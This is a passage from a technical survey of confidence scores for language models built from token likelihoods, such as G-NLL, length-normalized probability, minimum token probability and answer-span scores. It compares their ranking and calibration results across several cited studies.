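This is temperature scaling applied to all possible strings instead of a short list of candidates. Zenn and Geiping derive a formula for how the average of any property of the responses changes as α increases. For correctness, it gives:

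d(accuracy) / dα = Cov(correctness, log P(y | x))

The covariance is over responses to the same prompt, drawn from the power distribution. Raising α therefore improves accuracy on a prompt only if the likelier responses to that prompt are more often right. On most of the benchmarks this relationship was close to zero on average, so there is little reason to expect likelier responses to be better.

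The decoding results fit this explanation. Zenn and Geiping could almost always get likelier strings by moving a method's settings toward one end of their range, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose. Even at its best setting, no method reliably beat plain sampling at a temperature of 0.25 on all benchmarks. Power sampling consistently found likelier strings, but these were not always more accurate.

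Beam search was an outlier. The software that Zenn and Geiping used divides each score by the length of the string, and it produced unusually long responses with a lower total probability than the baseline. Beam search's poor accuracy is therefore not good evidence about how accurate a system is when it finds the most probable string.

These results come from the full paper, dated June 2026. The abstract that Zenn and Geiping published with the machine-learning conference ICML is more positive. It states that probability and correctness are often related, and that power sampling often finds strings that are both more probable and more correct than the baseline. It also states that beam search often finds strings with higher probability, whereas the June paper reports the opposite.

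### The likelihood of the single most likely string

*Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, 2024) gives a theoretical argument for using the likelihood of the most probable string as a measure of uncertainty. Other researchers had already used this likelihood as a baseline, under the name maximum sequence probability, but without deriving it from a general principle.

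The argument starts from scoring rules. A scoring rule gives a forecast a penalty that depends on the outcome. It is proper if no other forecast has a lower expected penalty than the true distribution. The Brier score is one example. Aichberger and colleagues compare two others:

- The logarithmic score is −log P(y′), where y′ is the string that occurs.
- The zero-one score is 0 if y′ is the most likely string according to the forecast, and 1 otherwise.

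In their derivation, Aichberger and colleagues treat a string sampled from the model as the outcome and define uncertainty as the expected penalty. This uncertainty has two parts, one from randomness in the model's output and one from uncertainty about the right model parameters. Computing the second part would mean averaging over every set of parameters that the training data might support. The derivation leaves it out, as most earlier work had done.

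With the logarithmic score, the remaining part is the entropy of the output, the average of −log P(y | x) over all strings. Estimating it requires many samples. With the zero-one score, it is

1 − P(y* | x), where y* is the most likely string.

The uncertainty is the chance that a new sample will differ from y*, the model's most likely answer. In the example about the unit of power, suppose "Alessandro Volta" has probability 0.4 and the remaining 0.1 is on other names. Then y* is "Alessandro Volta", and the uncertainty is 0.6.

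Aichberger and colleagues then replace 1 − P(y* | x) with −log P(y* | x), which is easier to compute accurately and ranks questions in the same order. For answers with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the first formula gives 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and the second gives 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30. The paper connects the two expressions with a proportionality sign, although they are not proportional.

#### The greedy approximation

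Finding y* for certain would mean comparing an enormous number of strings. Aichberger and colleagues use greedy decoding instead and call the result G-NLL, the negative log-likelihood of the greedy answer:

G-NLL = −Σₜ log max P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), taking the most probable token at each step

Greedy decoding can miss the most likely string. In the example, "James" has probability 0.5 and "Alessandro" has 0.4, so greedy decoding picks "James" and then "Watt". The resulting string has probability 0.3 and a G-NLL of 1.20, while the lowest negative log-likelihood of any string is 0.92.

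Aichberger and colleagues argue that it is usually harmless when greedy decoding misses the most likely string. They generated 2,000 artificial distributions over four-token strings from a 20-token vocabulary, small enough that they could check every string. Greedy decoding usually found a string whose probability was close to the maximum. On trivia questions, beam search gave only slightly better AUROC than greedy decoding, and the likelihood of one randomly sampled string did clearly worse than either.

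They also compare how many samples it takes to estimate each quantity. If strings with likelihoods close to the maximum together account for 30% of the probability, their bound guarantees that ten samples will include at least one of them with 95% probability. The corresponding bound for entropy depends on the full range of log-likelihoods, including those of very rare strings, and can be far larger.

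#### Results against sampling-based measures

The main experiments used free-form questions from TriviaQA, SVAMP (elementary arithmetic) and NQ-Open (real Google searches). The six models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Falcon Mamba 7B. Each model answered both in short phrases and in full sentences. Aichberger and colleagues graded the short answers by word overlap with a reference answer and, separately, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as judge. They graded the full sentences only with the judge.

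The table shows AUROC averaged over the models and datasets. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the sampled strings, and the semantic versions first group the strings by meaning.

| Measure | Strings needed | Short, word overlap | Short, model judge | Sentence, model judge | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-NLL | 1 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 10 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
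| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Predictive entropy | 10 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.68 |

G-NLL had the best AUROC in 13 of 18 combinations of model, answer style and grader. Its overall AUROC was only slightly higher than that of the best sampling-based measure (0.721 against 0.707), but it needed one string instead of ten. When the system rejected the 20% of answers with the highest uncertainty, accuracy on the rest was 72.9% with G-NLL and 72.0% with the best alternative.

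AUROC varies more between columns than between measures. With the same judge, the AUROC of G-NLL fell from 0.72 for short phrases to 0.62 for full sentences, probably because the extra words add to the negative log-likelihood without answering the question. G-NLL also did worse on the largest instruction-tuned model, where its AUROC on full sentences was 0.56, compared with 0.60 for the best alternative.

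#### Ranking and calibration

The derivation shows that −log P(y* | x) measures how predictable the model's output is, but no step uses the correct answer. A common mistake, such as "Sydney" for the capital of Australia, can therefore have very low uncertainty. Aichberger and colleagues acknowledge that low uncertainty does not guarantee a correct answer, particularly if the training data are consistently wrong.

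To connect predictability to correctness, the argument would also need to assume that the model tends to get questions right when its outputs are more predictable. The AUROC results support this assumption for short answers. The theory explains why someone might choose this measure of predictability over entropy, but the support for using it to find errors comes from experiments.

The argument provides even less support for calibration. The zero-one penalty depends on which string is most likely, but not on how likely it is. Two forecasts that put "James Watt" first, one with probability 0.51 and the other with 0.99, get the same penalty for every outcome, so the penalty gives no reason to believe that 0.99 is the right number. Aichberger and colleagues do not report calibration error. Taking the logarithm also leaves a score with no upper limit, which must be converted back before it can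 be read as a probability.

### Converting log-likelihoods to a 0-to-1 scale

Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025) do report calibration error in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*. They tested maximum sequence probability and three other methods on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters. They sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7, so the strings they scored were not necessarily the most likely ones, despite the "maximum" in the method's name.

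Hobelsberger and colleagues start with the negative log-likelihood of each answer, U, and convert it in two steps. First they find the 98th percentile of U over the evaluation set, q, and reduce any larger value to q. Then they rescale:

C = 1 − (U − U_min) / (q − U_min)

Here U_min is the smallest value in the set. The most likely answer in the set always gets a confidence of 1, and the least likely 2% get 0. Hobelsberger and colleagues describe this method as an extension of earlier work and cite Jiang and colleagues, who normalized over the candidates for each question instead.

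The conversion makes an answer's confidence depend on the other questions in the test. Suppose an answer has a raw probability of 0.50, so U is 0.69, and the smallest U in the set is 0.05. If q is 3, the answer's confidence is 0.78. If adding questions with long, improbable answers raises q to 8, the same answer from the same model has a confidence of 0.92. The most probable answer in a set always has a confidence of 1, even if every answer in the set is wrong.

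The table gives the results for maximum sequence probability on 500 questions from each dataset except SQuAD 2.0, which had 310 left after Hobelsberger and colleagues removed the unanswerable ones.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Average converted confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 0.790 | 0.587 | 0.203 | 0.673 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (extraction) | 0.890 | 0.780 | 0.122 | 0.836 |
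| TriviaQA (short facts) | 0.610 | 0.652 | 0.147 | 0.841 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | 0.690 | 0.646 | 0.104 | 0.838 |

BoolQ has the highest calibration error, which is surprising because its answers are single tokens. Average confidence is 20.3 percentage points below accuracy, and ECE is also 0.203. Apart from rounding, the two figures can match only if confidence is at or below accuracy in every bin, so the whole error is underconfidence.

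The conversion alone could produce this. If the raw probabilities of the yes-or-no answers ranged from 0.5 to 1, a raw probability of 0.80 would convert to a confidence of 0.68, and 0.70 would convert to 0.49. Perfectly calibrated raw scores would then look seriously underconfident. This is only a possible explanation, because the actual range of raw probabilities on BoolQ may be different.

AUROC avoids most of this difficulty because the conversion keeps the answers in order, except for ties among the 2% with the lowest probability. The values around 0.84 on three datasets are therefore good evidence that sequence probability ranked this model's answers well. On TriviaQA, it ranked them better than the model's stated confidence (0.70 for a single response) or agreement among five samples (0.79).

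Hobelsberger and colleagues recommend maximum sequence probability when ranking matters most. For calibrated confidence, they prefer CoCoA, which combines sequence likelihood with agreement among samples and had a lower ECE on three of the four datasets. However, the CoCoA scores went through the same kind of conversion, so the ECE comparison also depends on it. The raw probability needs no conversion because it lies between 0 and 1, but Hobelsberger and colleagues do not report its calibration error.

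## Length-normalized probability

Length normalization reduces the penalty that the raw sequence probability puts on long answers. It replaces the product of the token probabilities with an average. For an answer y with n tokens, the length-normalized probability is their geometric mean:

P_norm(y | x) = P(y | x)^(1/n) = exp[ (1/n) × Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ]

Suppose a user asks which physicist calculated the greatest mass that a white dwarf star can have. The model answers "Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar" in five tokens: "Sub", "rahman", "yan", "Chandra" and "sekhar". The first token has a probability of only 0.2, because the model puts the other 0.8 on other physicists. The four remaining tokens mostly complete the spelling of the name, and each has a probability of 0.9. The raw product is 0.2 × 0.9⁴ = 0.13. The logarithms of the five probabilities add up to −2.03 and average −0.406,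 so the length-normalized probability is exp(−0.406) = 0.67.

Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a language model predicts a text, is the reciprocal of the length-normalized probability, here 1/0.67 = 1.50. This means the model was, on average, as uncertain at each token as if it were choosing among 1.5 equally likely options. Ranking answers from low to high perplexity gives the same order as ranking them from high to low normalized probability. For this reason, *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) describes perplexity as essentially a form of length normalization.

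Normalization can change the ranking only between answers with different numbers of tokens. Among answers of the same length, it raises every score but keeps the order, so it affects calibration but not AUROC.

Including the end marker changes the normalized score even when the marker has probability 1. If the model always stops after "sekhar", the product stays at 0.13, but the average covers six tokens instead of five, so the normalized score rises from 0.67 to 0.71. *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA* (Lee, Sung and colleagues, 2026) includes the marker. The calculations below leave it out.

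### Why it is not a probability

The raw probabilities of all complete answers add up to at most one, but their length-normalized probabilities can add up to more. In the earlier example about the unit of power, "Alessandro Volta", "James Watt" and "James Joule" had raw probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. If each name takes two tokens, the normalized probabilities are the square roots of these, 0.63, 0.55 and 0.45, which add up to 1.63.

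The length-normalized probabilities of all possible strings can add up to infinity. The softmax function gives every token a probability above zero. If no token's probability ever falls below some positive number ε, then every string has a normalized score of at least ε, however long it is, and there are infinitely many strings when length is unlimited. *MARS* (2024) notes that the score does not correspond to a probability distribution, although researchers use it in place of the sequence probability in uncertainty measures.

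The 0.67 in the example is the probability each of the five tokens would need for their product to be 0.13 if all five were equally probable. It is therefore not the chance that the model writes this answer, or that it names this physicist. The definition also does not imply that 67% of answers with this score should be right. The score could be calibrated on some set of questions, but only an experiment can show that. Lee, Sung and colleagues state that the score is "not an estimate of answer probability", and they base their comparisons on how well it ranks answers.

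### From machine translation to uncertainty estimation

Length normalization was already familiar in machine translation, where systems search for probable sentences and so tend to favor short ones. Later papers on uncertainty often cite Murray and Chiang's 2018 work for this problem. A common remedy is to divide each candidate translation's log-likelihood by its length, as the beam search software in Zenn and Geiping's experiments does.

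Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, applied the same division by length to measures of uncertainty. They called the result a "rate", a term from information theory for uncertainty per symbol. Translation systems use the division to choose among candidates for one sentence, but Malinin and Gales used it to compare outputs for different inputs. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) then used normalized log-likelihoods to estimate uncertainty in question answering.

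*Semantic Uncertainty* interprets normalization as assuming that an output's expected uncertainty does not depend on its length, which it considers only sometimes approximately true. The 2023 survey *Uncertainty in Natural Language Processing* objects that normalization does not capture the greater difficulty of long texts.

Dividing the negative log-likelihood by length makes sense if each token adds about the same amount of uncertainty. But a short answer often contains only one real choice, such as which person to name, so its negative log-likelihood hardly grows with length. Dividing by the number of tokens then makes the same uncertainty look smaller in a longer answer.

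### One uncertain choice among easy tokens

In the Chandrasekhar example, if the model departed from the four spelling tokens only to write the same name another way, it would name Chandrasekhar in 20% of samples. The raw product of 0.13 somewhat underestimates this rate, and the normalized score of 0.67 is far too high.

The distortion increases with the number of easy tokens. If the first token has probability 0.2 and all the others have probability 1, the raw product is 0.2 at any length. The geometric mean is 0.45 for a two-token name, 0.72 for five tokens and 0.85 for ten. Longer answers now score higher for the same degree of doubt, which reverses the original bias. Rare names often take more tokens than common ones, so normalization may inflate confidence most for people the model learned little about.

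The raw product has the opposite problem when many tokens are mildly uncertain for reasons that don't matter. Asked what causes the tides, a model might write "the gravitational pull of the Moon and the Sun". Suppose this is nine tokens, each with probability 0.8 because the same explanation could be phrased differently. The product is 0.8⁹ = 0.13, the same as for Chandrasekhar, even though there is little uncertainty about the explanation.

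Two simpler scores use the same token probabilities. The arithmetic mean adds them up and divides by their number. The minimum keeps only the lowest:

P_mean = (1/n) × Σₜ pₜ  and  P_min = minₜ pₜ, where pₜ is the probability of token t

| Score | Chandrasekhar (0.2, then four at 0.9) | Tides (nine at 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw product | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Geometric mean | 0.67 | 0.80 |
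| Arithmetic mean | 0.76 | 0.80 |

For any answer, the scores in each column never decrease from top to bottom. Multiplying the lowest probability by numbers no greater than one cannot raise it, and an average cannot fall below the lowest value. The arithmetic mean is even less sensitive to the uncertain choice than the geometric mean, because one very low probability can reduce it by at most 1/n.

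The minimum works well for both answers in the table, but it ignores how many uncertain choices there are. If the nine tokens were digits of a number instead of parts of a phrase, one wrong digit would make the answer wrong. The minimum and both averages would still be 0.80, but the model would write that number in only 13% of samples, so the raw product would be the most sensible of the four scores. No fixed rule for combining the probabilities can be right for both the phrase and the number, because the probabilities alone don't distinguish doubt about wording from doubt about content.

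### Detecting errors in translation and speech

Malinin and Gales tested whether normalization helps find bad outputs. They trained ten copies of a translation model and six of a speech recognition model from different random starting points, then combined the predictions of each model's copies. They sorted the outputs from most to least uncertain and replaced them one by one with the correct translation or transcript. If the uncertainty score is useful, average quality rises quickly because the worst outputs are replaced early. Their measure, the prediction rejection ratio, is 100% if uncertainty tracks quality perfectly and 0% if it is uninformative.

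The table compares the negative log-likelihood of the system's best output with the same quantity divided by length.

| Test set | Not normalized | Normalized |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobook speech, clean | 56.3% | 68.5% |
| Audiobook speech, harder | 54.4% | 76.0% |
| Recorded meetings | 26.6% | 66.8% |
| English to German, newstest14 | 30.7% | 46.6% |
| English to German, second test set | 33.6% | 45.5% |

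Normalization helped on every test set, and also with the other five uncertainty measures Malinin and Gales tried. Without normalization, three of those measures did slightly worse than chance on the recorded meetings.

This is strong evidence for translation and speech, but length normalization will probably help less with short answers. Whole sentences can differ in length by dozens of tokens, while most short answers differ by only a few. Malinin and Gales also judged transcripts by word error rate, which divides the number of errors by the length of the correct transcript. One wrong word gives an error rate of 5% in a twenty-word transcript and 25% in a four-word one. An average over tokens suits a measure of errors per word, but one wrong name usually makes a whole short answer wrong.

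#### When normalization hurt

Malinin and Gales also tested whether uncertainty could identify inputs unlike the training data. In one test, they gave French sentences to the English-to-German system. Without normalization, the entropy estimate based on sequence likelihood had an AUROC of 0.51 for telling the French inputs from ordinary English ones, which is close to chance. With normalization, the AUROC fell to 0.22, meaning the system was usually more confident on the French than on the English.

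The system was highly confident because it often copied the French words into its output instead of translating them, and gave the copied tokens high probabilities. Malinin and Gales think normalization made this worse in long sentences, which are more likely to contain a token that the system fails to copy. That token gets a much higher uncertainty, which a sum preserves but an average over many confidently copied tokens masks. For example, thirty tokens with probability 0.99 and one with probability 0.05 have a product of 0.04 but a geometric mean of 0.90.

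They describe French as the only exception and say that German input did not show the same effect. Their figures for German are less clear, because normalization lowered the AUROC of the same entropy estimate from 0.37 to 0.35 but improved the measures based on disagreement among the ten models.

In short answers, the predictable tokens that finish spelling a name can raise the average and hide the model's uncertainty about which name to give, just as copied words hide a failed copy. One uncertain token affects the average more in a five-token name than in a thirty-token sentence, but it is also more likely to decide whether the answer is right.

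### GPT-3 on free-form questions

Si, Gan and colleagues (2022) drew a fairly positive conclusion from an early test of the normalized score on short free-form answers. Their paper, *Prompting GPT-3 to Be Reliable*, tested code-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, on questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. HotpotQA questions require combining at least two facts. The prompt contained example questions and answers but no passages to consult, and an answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the reference.

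Si and colleagues compared the normalized probability with self-consistency, for which they sampled ten answers at a temperature of 0.7, kept the most frequent one and used its share of the samples as confidence. On Natural Questions, they also tested DPR-BERT, a much smaller system that retrieves passages and extracts an answer from them.

| Questions | System and score | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
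|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | DPR-BERT | 0.361 | 0.294 | 0.335 |
| | GPT-3, normalized probability | 0.405 | 0.189 | 0.233 |
| | GPT-3, self-consistency | 0.402 | 0.143 | 0.201 |
| TriviaQA | GPT-3, normalized probability | 0.738 | 0.038 | 0.159 |
| | GPT-3, self-consistency | 0.732 | 0.119 | 0.165 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-3, normalized probability | 0.298 | 0.250 | 0.235 |
| | GPT-3, self-consistency | 0.285 | 0.207 | 0.199 |

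Both GPT-3 scores had much lower calibration error than DPR-BERT on Natural Questions. The normalized probability was better calibrated than self-consistency on TriviaQA and worse on the other two datasets. Most of the calibration error came from overconfidence, as one would expect if easy tokens raise the average.

A constant score equal to the model's overall accuracy would have a Brier score of 0.241 on Natural Questions, 0.193 on TriviaQA and 0.209 on HotpotQA. The normalized probability is clearly better than this constant on TriviaQA, barely better on Natural Questions and worse on HotpotQA.

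Length-normalized probability ranked the answers usefully on all three datasets. Among the 10% of answers with the highest normalized scores, accuracy was 83.1% on Natural Questions, 95.4% on TriviaQA and 68.1% on HotpotQA. On Natural Questions, accuracy in the top 10% was 77.0% for self-consistency and 60.1% for DPR-BERT. With only ten samples, many answers probably tied for the highest self-consistency score, which would make it harder to pick out the very best. In the top half, self-consistency did better, with 62.0% accuracy against 58.8% for normalized probability.

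Calibration also depended on the prompt. On Natural Questions, the ECE of the normalized score was 0.117 with two examples, 0.244 with eight and 0.134 with 64, while accuracy rose steadily from 37.0% to 42.8%. The number of examples changed ECE by up to 0.127, so the gap of 0.046 between the normalized score and self-consistency on the same questions is weak evidence that self-consistency is better calibrated. Using examples from a different dataset did little harm to calibration. With examples from Natural Questions, ECE on TriviaQA was only 0.016, compared with 0.331 for DPR-BERT trained on Natural Questions.

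#### Comparison with the earlier negative finding

Si and colleagues concluded that GPT-3's probabilities are calibrated to reflect accuracy, though still imperfectly, while Jiang and colleagues had found T5, BART and GPT-2 poorly calibrated. The two conclusions are compatible because the studies differ in several ways:

- **Model.** Jiang and colleagues tested older models, both off the shelf and fine-tuned on question answering. GPT-3 was a later and more capable model that saw only a few examples in its prompt.
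- **Score.** Jiang and colleagues used the candidate-normalized probability, while Si and colleagues used the geometric mean.
- **Format.** The earlier models chose from lists of candidates, while GPT-3 wrote its own answers.

Since all three changed together, the comparison can't show which of them mattered. Si and colleagues also used a different standard of success. Their main claim is that GPT-3 is better calibrated than DPR-BERT, which was very poorly calibrated. An ECE of 0.189 or 0.250 would hardly count as good calibration in absolute terms.

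### Raw and normalized scores in recent tests

Recent papers often use either raw or length-normalized likelihood without testing the other on the same short answers. Hobelsberger and colleagues, for example, tested only raw likelihood. Existing comparisons show small differences between the two scores.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) compares raw and length-normalized probabilities on five datasets of image questions with short answers. It tests them as one component of a larger uncertainty measure called UMPIRE, so the comparison is indirect. UMPIRE had higher AUROC with raw probabilities on three of the five datasets, but no difference was larger than 0.010. It had lower ECE with normalized probabilities on three. Normalization reduced ECE from 0.042 to 0.019 on one dataset and raised it from 0.038 to 0.062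 on another. The paper recommends raw probabilities for short answers and normalized ones for long answers, whose raw probabilities become very small.

Aichberger and colleagues also favor the raw likelihood, for theoretical reasons. Their measure is based on the chance that a new sample will differ from the model's most likely answer, and they call the normalized version heuristic. Suppose a two-token answer has token probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, which gives a raw probability of 0.45. This answer and the Chandrasekhar answer both have a normalized score of 0.67, but a new sample would differ from the two-token answer 55% of the time and from the Chandrasekhar answer 87% of the time.

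There is a little evidence that normalization helps. The T5 system of Lee, Han and colleagues gets one answer from retrieved documents and another from a collection of earlier questions and answers, then keeps the one with higher confidence. Normalization slightly improved this choice. Two answers to the same question may differ only in length, as "Liddell" and "Eric Liddell" do, and the raw score would then tend to favor the shorter one for no good reason.

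The raw score therefore seems a reasonable default for ranking short answers to different questions, but the evidence is thin. The evidence on calibration favors neither the raw nor the length-normalized score.

#### Overconfidence in recent open models

The 2026 study by Lee, Sung and colleagues shows how poorly calibrated the normalized score can be. They tested four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Mistral families. The models answered questions about technical and encyclopedic documents without seeing the documents. Some had been further trained on the document collection, but this hardly improved their answers.

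Across five combinations of model and document collection, ECE ranged from 0.49 to 0.72 and AUROC from 0.65 to 0.81. For the Llama model, the average normalized score was 0.648, but only 7.3% of the answers were correct. Even so, accuracy rose from 1.0% in the lowest tenth of scores to 24.1% in the highest. The questions were unusually hard to answer from memory, and the grading rule rejected some paraphrases, so ECE would probably be lower on ordinary trivia questions.

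A prompt error in the same study gives some evidence about how answer length affects calibration. A faulty template prevented the Llama model from ending its answers on the technical documents, so they ran to the 64-token limit, with a median of 45 words. After Lee, Sung and colleagues corrected the template, the median was seven words. Accuracy was almost the same (5.9% before and 5.1% after), but ECE fell from 0.686 to 0.487.

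If scores exceeded accuracy in every bin, which is likely when accuracy is this low, ECE equals the average score minus accuracy. The average normalized score would then be about 0.75 for the long answers and 0.54 for the short ones. Extra words that were easy to predict would explain the higher average for the long answers, but the new template could also have changed the probabilities in other ways.

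#### Tests of the minimum

Lee, Sung and colleagues also tried the minimum token probability and two other scores based on the token distributions. The AUROC values of these scores on the two document collections ranged from 0.57 to 0.82, about the same as for the geometric mean. The minimum avoids the dilution in the Chandrasekhar example, but it was not clearly better at ranking answers.

In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared five scores on program repairs, security fixes and changes requested by code reviewers, using 14 models. They first converted each score to a probability with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to graded examples. The minimum token probability gave the best calibration overall, ahead of both the geometric and the arithmetic mean.

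The minimum token probability is well suited to code revision because most of the tokens are trivial to predict and a single wrong edit can make the whole revision fail. A short answer has fewer easy tokens, so averaging is less likely to mask a low probability on the important one.

Lin and colleagues also tested an average of the K lowest token probabilities, with K chosen separately for each output, to reduce the influence of a single misleading token. With K = 2, the Chandrasekhar answer would score (0.2 + 0.9)/2 = 0.55. They point out that a correct token can have a low probability because several alternatives are equally correct or because the token is rare. In a short answer, the least probable token may be an optional "the" at the start, in which case the minimum measures doubt about the wording instead of the name.

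## Scoring only the words that state the answer

An answer-span score uses only the tokens that state the answer, so it avoids much of the penalty for optional words. In an earlier example, "The answer is James Watt" had a raw score of 0.18 and "James Watt" had 0.72. The answer-span score of the full sentence is 0.90, because the model names Watt 90% of the time after "The answer is". The bare name still scores 0.72 because the model sometimes starts its response with "The" instead.

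### Extractive readers and generators

Two different measurements go by this name. An extractive reader picks a span from a supplied passage instead of writing an answer. For every token in the passage, it computes one probability that the answer starts there and another that it ends there. The score of the span from token i to token j is usually the product:

score(i, j) = P_start(i) × P_end(j), with i no later than j

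If the reader gives "James" a start probability of 0.7 and "Watt" an end probability of 0.8, the span "James Watt" scores 0.56. There are two factors however long the span is, so this score has no built-in penalty for length. But the start probabilities add up to one over the passage, even if the passage does not contain the answer, unless the reader has a "no answer" option. If Watt's name occurs twice, the two mentions share the probability. (The models of Jiang and colleagues also chose spans from a passage, but their scores came from the chain rule, as for generated text.)

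A generator's answer-span score is the probability of the answer tokens within text that the model wrote itself. Write c for the words before the answer and a₁, … aₘ for the answer tokens:

P_span = P(a₁ | x, c) × P(a₂ | x, c, a₁) × … × P(aₘ | x, c, a₁, …, aₘ₋₁)

Researchers often replace the product with a geometric or arithmetic mean. The rest of this section is about generators.

### Finding the span

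The simplest way to find the answer is to prescribe a format. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma and colleagues at RBC Borealis told models to write the final number after four hash signs, and a pattern-matching program extracted it. They found that models needed a solved example in the prompt to follow the format. A Llama model trained on outputs of DeepSeek-R1 had learned to put its final answers in a box instead. Ma and colleagues think this mismatch is the main reason the model scored below its published accuracy. When the program misses an answer, a correct response can count as wrong, and the confidence score may come from the wrong tokens.

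A program can also search the response for the answer string, but it may match the wrong occurrence if the string appears more than once. In a word problem about 12 eggs, the first "12" in the response may be copied from the question and have a probability close to 1 even if the final answer is doubtful. A span that stops too early can also score too high, like the string "James" without an end marker in the earlier example.

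When answers have no fixed format, a second model can identify the words that state the answer. Its output then has to be matched to tokens in the original response, which Lin, Trivedi and Sun describe in *Contextualized Sequence Likelihood* as a challenge in its own right. The match fails if, for example, the second model corrects a spelling mistake.

### Dependence on the preceding text

Even a correctly located span has a more basic problem, which is that its probability depends on the words before it. Suppose a model solves a word problem step by step, and half of its sampled solutions end in 12 and half in 15. In each solution, the final number has probability 0.99 given the reasoning, and the other number has the remaining 0.01. The answer-span score is therefore 0.99 for nearly every response. The chance that the model answers 12 is an average over reasoning paths r:

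P(12 | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(12 | x, r) = 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.50

At most one of the two numbers is right, so no more than half of these answers are correct.

The model's uncertainty is in the reasoning, perhaps at a single step where it either adds or subtracts. Scoring the whole response includes this uncertainty, but averaging over tokens almost hides it. If the token at that step has probability 0.5 and 100 others have 0.99, the raw product for the whole response is 0.18. The geometric mean is 0.983, compared with 0.990 without the uncertain step.

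A confidence score can reasonably take the reasoning into account. *Probability is Not Enough* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes uncertainty about a question before any reasoning from uncertainty about an answer given particular reasoning. *CALIBER* (2026), which studies confidence that models state in words, makes a similar distinction between whether a model can solve the question and whether a given answer is right. A user with a worked solution wants the confidence for that solution. A careful reader who found the faulty step could give one answer high confidence and the other low. The answer-span score is 0.99 for both because it measures how predictable the number is after the reasoning, even if the reasoning is wrong.

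A direct one-phrase answer has little or no text before the span. In the Chandrasekhar example, the first token of the name has probability 0.2, so the span's score reflects the doubt about which physicist to name. Even a one-sentence answer can move that doubt outside the span. If the model begins "The Indian-American astrophysicist", the name that follows might have probability 0.95, and the doubt is now in the choice of "Indian", which the span excludes.

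### Arithmetic answers after reasoning

Ma and colleagues (August 2026) measured how much this matters for calibration. They tested five open models on three sets of arithmetic word problems: GSM8K, GSMHard (a version of GSM8K with larger numbers) and SVAMP. The test sets had 1,319, 400 and 300 problems. The models wrote out their reasoning and then gave a number, and Ma and colleagues computed four scores from each response: the arithmetic and geometric means of the token probabilities, for the full response and for the answer alone. (They call the geometric means "joint" probabilities, although they are length-normalized.)

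The table gives the expected calibration error of each score.

| Model | Dataset | Accuracy | Full, arithmetic | Full, geometric | Answer, arithmetic | Answer, geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 0.824 | 0.053 | 0.117 | 0.166 | 0.165 |
| | GSMHard | 0.350 | 0.457 | 0.320 | 0.622 | 0.615 |
| | SVAMP | 0.827 | 0.057 | 0.170 | 0.169 | 0.171 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GSM8K | 0.775 | 0.124 | 0.092 | 0.218 | 0.218 |
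| | GSMHard | 0.258 | 0.636 | 0.597 | 0.725 | 0.722 |
| | SVAMP | 0.820 | 0.068 | 0.035 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | GSM8K | 0.650 | 0.253 | 0.219 | 0.304 | 0.302 |
| | GSMHard | 0.320 | 0.588 | 0.556 | 0.637 | 0.631 |
| | SVAMP | 0.728 | 0.164 | 0.127 | 0.244 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 8B | GSM8K | 0.958 | 0.006 | 0.018 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| | GSMHard | 0.810 | 0.144 | 0.128 | 0.190 | 0.190 |
| | SVAMP | 0.972 | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
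| Qwen3 4B | GSM8K | 0.938 | 0.035 | 0.028 | 0.062 | 0.062 |
| | GSMHard | 0.701 | 0.266 | 0.256 | 0.298 | 0.298 |
| | SVAMP | 0.943 | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

The answer-only scores were close to 1 almost regardless of accuracy. If the scores were too high throughout, their average equals accuracy plus ECE, which is between 0.95 and 1.00 in every row. For the two Qwen models, the ECE is almost exactly the share of wrong answers, as it would be if every answer scored 1. The choice of mean hardly matters for scores this close to 1, and the two answer-only columns never differ by more than 0.007.

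The arithmetic mean over the full response had lower ECE than the answer-only scores for every model and dataset. Ma and colleagues state this for full-response scores generally, but the geometric mean was slightly worse than an answer-only score on SVAMP for Llama 3.1 (0.170 against 0.169) and Qwen3 8B (0.033 against 0.028). The geometric mean had lower ECE than the arithmetic mean in 11 of the 15 rows, including all five for GSMHard. Ma and colleagues attribute this to its greater sensitivity to occasional improbable steps.

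Some of the differences are small for the size of the test sets. On GSMHard, the 95% intervals for the arithmetic means of the full response and the answer overlap for three of the five models. For Qwen3 8B, the interval is 0.101 to 0.189 for the full response and 0.149 to 0.238 for the answer. But both scores come from the same responses, so overlap does not show that the difference is due to chance. An interval for the difference would be more informative.

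#### Information in the reasoning

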